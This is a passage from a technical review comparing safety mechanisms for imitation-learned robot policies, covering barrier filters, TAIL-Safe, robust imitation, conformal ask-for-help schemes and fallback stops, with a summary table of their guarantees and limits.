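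The calculation needs a correct model of the motion. If the hand approaches at 0.5 metres a second when it is 15 centimetres away, the gripper has to retreat at 0.4 metres a second. A filter that assumed a still hand would let the gripper advance at 0.1 metres a second. A heavy arm that takes time to slow down needs a larger margin than this example allows. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) note in *To Do or Not to Do* that robots trained by imitation often have no reliable dynamics model, which makes such filters hard to use.

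Someone also has to define the unsafe states, and sensors have to recognise them. A minimum distance from a hand is easy to define, but the filter can't protect the hand if the camera doesn't detect it. It is much harder to write a formula for the states in which a half-full cup is about to spill.

If the model, the sensors and h are correct, and the motors can always carry out an allowed command, the robot never leaves the safe set. This holds for any policy, even one trained on poor demonstrations. The filter can check every motor command, so it can react in the middle of a chunk. However, when the filter changes the robot's motion, the robot may encounter observations missing from the demonstrations, and the policy may then be unable to complete the task.

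### A guarantee about task success

Ahmed and colleagues propose a filter that does not need a model of the environment. They define a policy as having an execution guarantee if it reaches its highest attainable success rate whenever it starts in a particular region. A policy whose best rate is 70% can meet this definition while failing in 30% of runs, and the definition does not limit the harm those failures can cause.

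To find the region, they generate many gripper positions near the demonstrated ones and score each in two ways. One score is high when the goal object is near the centre of the camera image. For the other, software reconstructs the scene in three dimensions from photographs and renders the view from that position. The policy's own image encoder turns the view into a vector, and with D the vector's distance from those of the demonstrations, scaled by their normal variation, the score is

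$$\text{recognisability}=\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 D^2\big)$$

Positions that score well on both belong to the region. When the policy is about to move the gripper out of the region, a correction similar to a barrier filter steers it back. This requires a gripper that can move in any direction, and assumes that anything blocking the view also blocked it in the demonstrations.

The researchers tested the method with two kinds of diffusion policy on a real robot arm that sorted candy. The policies succeeded in 50% to 70% of runs without the correction, depending on the policy and the clutter on the table, and in 82% to 87% with it. When the tests combined new starting positions, pushes during the run and unfamiliar objects, the correction raised success from 45% to 83% for one policy and from 42% to 84% for the other.

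These are large improvements, but they fall short of the formal argument's conclusion that a policy kept inside the region will eventually reach its goal. The real robot still failed in at least 13% of runs, so either it left the region or staying there was not enough. One likely reason is that the region does not account for whether the gripper can grasp the object, a limitation Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge. A position can also offer a clear, familiar view of a candy while someone's fingers are next to it.

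### TAIL-Safe's learned safety value

TAIL-Safe adds a graspability score, which measures how well the gripper lines up with a possible grasp. A small network changes the weights on visibility, recognisability and graspability as the task proceeds, because the gripper hides the object during the grasp. The score h for the current situation and action is the weighted sum minus a threshold, and it is positive if the task still seems achievable.

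A good score now may still precede a failure, so Ahmed and Begum train a second network, Q, to predict the lowest score in the rest of the run:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\approx\min_{k\ge t}\,h(s_k,a_k)$$

If the coming scores are 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, the target for Q is the lowest, −0.2, which signals trouble two steps ahead. Training Q requires examples of failure. To get them, the researchers photographed the workspace 100 times, built a virtual copy in about 20 minutes, and ran the policy there about 500 times per task with displaced objects and added noise. About 40% of the runs failed.

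On the robot, the policy's action goes ahead unchanged if Q is at least zero. Otherwise the software moves the action a in the direction that raises Q fastest:

$$a\leftarrow a+0.05\,\frac{\nabla_a Q}{\lVert\nabla_a Q\rVert}$$

The method repeats this until Q reaches zero, or stops after ten attempts. It works only if Q rises clearly towards better actions. A comparison network trained only to separate safe from unsafe steps did so accurately, but its output was almost flat in the unsafe region, and corrections based on it succeeded only 6.9% of the time. Ahmed and Begum therefore add a training term that makes Q peak at the actions from successful runs and decrease away from them.

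TAIL-Safe was tested on a Franka arm with two tasks: picking up a candy and placing an object in a bowl. The objects were moved by up to 5 centimetres and turned by up to 30 degrees. Without TAIL-Safe, the policy succeeded in 20% to 25% of runs. With it, the policy succeeded in all 50 runs of each task. The reported 25% cannot be exact, since it would mean 12.5 successes out of 50, but the improvement is too large for rounding to explain. Fifty successes in 50 runs are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

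Ahmed and Begum describe the assurance as empirical. It depends on Q being accurate and on conditions staying within the range of the virtual runs. Predictions became unreliable when the researchers moved objects further, and the virtual copy had predicted success for 8% of the real grasp failures. Q measures only how likely the task is to succeed, so an action that raises Q could bring the gripper closer to a person. To prevent that, an engineer would have to add the person's safety to the score.

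### Staying close to the expert when the model is wrong

*Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee with a stronger mathematical basis. Its system has two layers. The upper layer is a policy that learns to match both the expert's actions and how those actions change with the state, so it learns to correct small deviations. The lower layer uses a model to predict the next state and attributes any difference between the predicted and measured states to effects the model leaves out, such as wind. It then adds a smoothed command to cancel those effects.

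With $X_t$ the system's actual state and $x_t^*$ the state the expert would have reached, the guarantee is

$$\max_t\,\mathbb E\lVert X_t-x_t^*\rVert\;\le\;\rho_{\text{policy}}(n)+\rho_{\text{model}}$$

The first term shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n as the number of demonstrations n grows. The second term covers effects missing from the model and does not shrink with more demonstrations.

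To compute these limits, the engineer needs a model of the system and a known bound on the size of the effects it leaves out. The policy and the expert must respond smoothly, and runs from different starting points must move towards each other at a known rate under the expert's control. Gahlawat and colleagues tested the system on a simulated problem with four state variables. After training on 20 runs, the upper layer alone became unstable when they added unmodelled effects, but the two layers together stayed close to the expert. This test was very different from using a camera-based policy to handle objects.

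The bound limits only the expected distance, so larger deviations remain possible. If the expected distance is at most 1 centimetre, the chance of being more than 10 centimetres away at a given moment could still be as high as 10%. Staying close to the expert's path is also safe only if that path is safe now. If the expert drove down an empty street and a child now stands in the way, following the expert's path more accurately makes a collision more likely.

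### Asking a person for help

A robot that is uncertain can ask someone before it acts. In KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model proposes several next steps and assigns a probability to each. If more than one remains plausible, the robot asks the user which one they meant. For example, if the user asks it to put the bowl in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, it might ask which bowl to use.

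Conformal calibration determines which options count as plausible. The engineer collects, say, 99 situations with known correct answers and scores each as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If the 95th smallest score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.40 to the metal one, the robot keeps both and asks which to use. It goes ahead with the plastic bowl if the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, because only that option is left.

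In similar situations, the remaining options include the correct one at least 95% of the time. Unlike the detectors' false-alarm bound, this guarantee limits mistakes, because the calibration data include the correct answers. It assumes the person chooses correctly when asked. It covers only the choice of what to do, so a robot that chooses the right bowl may still drop it.

The imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, described earlier, applies the idea to every action. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model assigns probability 0.9 to braking and 0.1 to continuing, while another assigns 0.7 and 0.3. The imitator brakes with probability 0.7, continues with probability 0.1, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.2.

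If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would. Let θ be the probability of asking. Including the actions the demonstrator chooses when asked, the total probability of any action a satisfies

$$P(a)\;\le\;(1+\theta)\,\pi_E(a)$$

An action the demonstrator would never take in that situation therefore has probability zero. If the first model is correct, the car continues with probability 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.12, compared with 0.1 for the demonstrator.

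The factor can grow over a long task. If θ is 0.01 at each of 500 steps, multiplying the factors gives 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. An accident with a one-in-a-million probability under the demonstrator could have a probability of up to about one in 7,000. The expected number of steps at which θ exceeds any fixed level is finite, so frequent requests for help eventually end, but early learning can require many of them.

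This is one of the few guarantees that covers unforeseen situations, because the imitator asks the demonstrator for help when the plausible models' predictions differ. The guarantee depends on the set of models including the true demonstrator. Nobody knows how to maintain such a set for a network with billions of weights, and the candy-picking test showed that five trained copies are a poor substitute. The demonstrator must also answer in time. A driving policy that makes 20 decisions a second cannot wait ten seconds for advice about a pedestrian.

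### When stopping is dangerous

Sentinel stops the robot after an alarm. Stopping is reasonable for an arm above an empty table, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash. A walking robot falls over if its motors lose power. An arm that has trapped someone's finger keeps squeezing if it holds its position, and an arm carrying a pan of hot oil may drop it if it opens its gripper.

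The right way to stop depends on the machine. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes between cutting the power immediately, braking before cutting the power, and braking with the power left on. For automated vehicles, a minimal risk condition is a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, such as standing on the hard shoulder. Reaching it may take half a minute of driving in traffic, so the car needs a backup system that can still steer and detect the car's surroundings.

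A fallback can help only if the alarm comes while the system can still reach a safe state. TAIL-Safe gave about 0.4 seconds of warning on average. That may be enough for a slow robot arm, but a car at 30 metres per second travels 12 metres in that time and needs another 75 metres to stop, even braking firmly at 6 metres per second squared.

The fallback should also not depend on whatever has just failed. If a policy misreads the road because of fog, a backup policy trained on the same clear-weather recordings will probably misread it too. A simple controller that uses radar and brakes the car in its lane is more likely to work, and engineers can test or verify it separately.

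False alarms matter more when the fallback carries a risk. Suppose a detector has a false-alarm rate of 5% per trip and one in 10,000 emergency stops causes a crash. Over a million trips, unnecessary stops would cause about five crashes. If the detector prevented fewer than five, the fleet would be safer without it. Raising the threshold reduces unnecessary stops but lets more real failures continue. Conformal calibration on successful runs cannot determine the right balance, because that also depends on how often failures occur, how many the detector catches in time, and how dangerous each response is.

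### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Inputs | Computation | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty score | Camera images | Distance from familiar images | With calibration, a limit on false alarms | New successes resemble the calibration runs | Harmless changes; failures that look familiar |
| Sentinel | Sampled chunks, video, task description | Disagreement between chunks; questions to a vision-language model | Limit on the chunk score's false alarms | Similar successful runs; overlapping chunks | Fast failures with consistent actions |
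| FAIL-Detect | Observations; actions for some scores | Learned score with a threshold that changes over time | Limit on false alarms | Similar successful runs | Changed scenes; failures with low scores |
| *SAFE* | Internal features of the policy | Learned failure score | Limit on false alarms for the calibrated tasks | Similar successful runs | New tasks may have different scores |
| Control barrier filter | State, proposed command | Closest command that satisfies the barrier condition | The robot stays in the safe set | Correct model, sensors and safe set; capable motors | Unmodelled motion; hazards nobody defined |
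| Execution-guarantee set | Gripper position, camera view | Steering back to familiar views of the goal | The policy's best success rate, in theory | Free movement; no new obstruction | Bad grasps; harm unrelated to the view |
| TAIL-Safe | State, proposed action | Raising a learned prediction of the lowest future score | None; the assurance is empirical | Accurate Q; conditions like the virtual runs | Larger displacements; hazards missing from the score |
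| Two-layer robust scheme | State, system model | Imitation plus cancellation of unmodelled effects | Limit on expected distance from the expert | Bounded model error; runs that converge under the expert | Hazards on the expert's path; contact with objects |
| KnowNo | Instruction, scene, possible next steps | Asking if several options remain plausible | The correct option is kept at a chosen rate | Similar situations; correct human answers | Faulty movements; unfamiliar situations |
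| Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator | Full history, models of the demonstrator | Lowest plausible probability for each action; asking with the rest | Limit on events unlikely under the demonstrator | The true demonstrator is among the models and can answer | Large networks; urgent decisions; harm the demonstrator causes |
| Fallback controller | Alarm, independent sensors | Manoeuvre to a safer state | Depends on separate tests or proofs | A safe state is still within reach | Late alarms; shared faults; dangerous stops |
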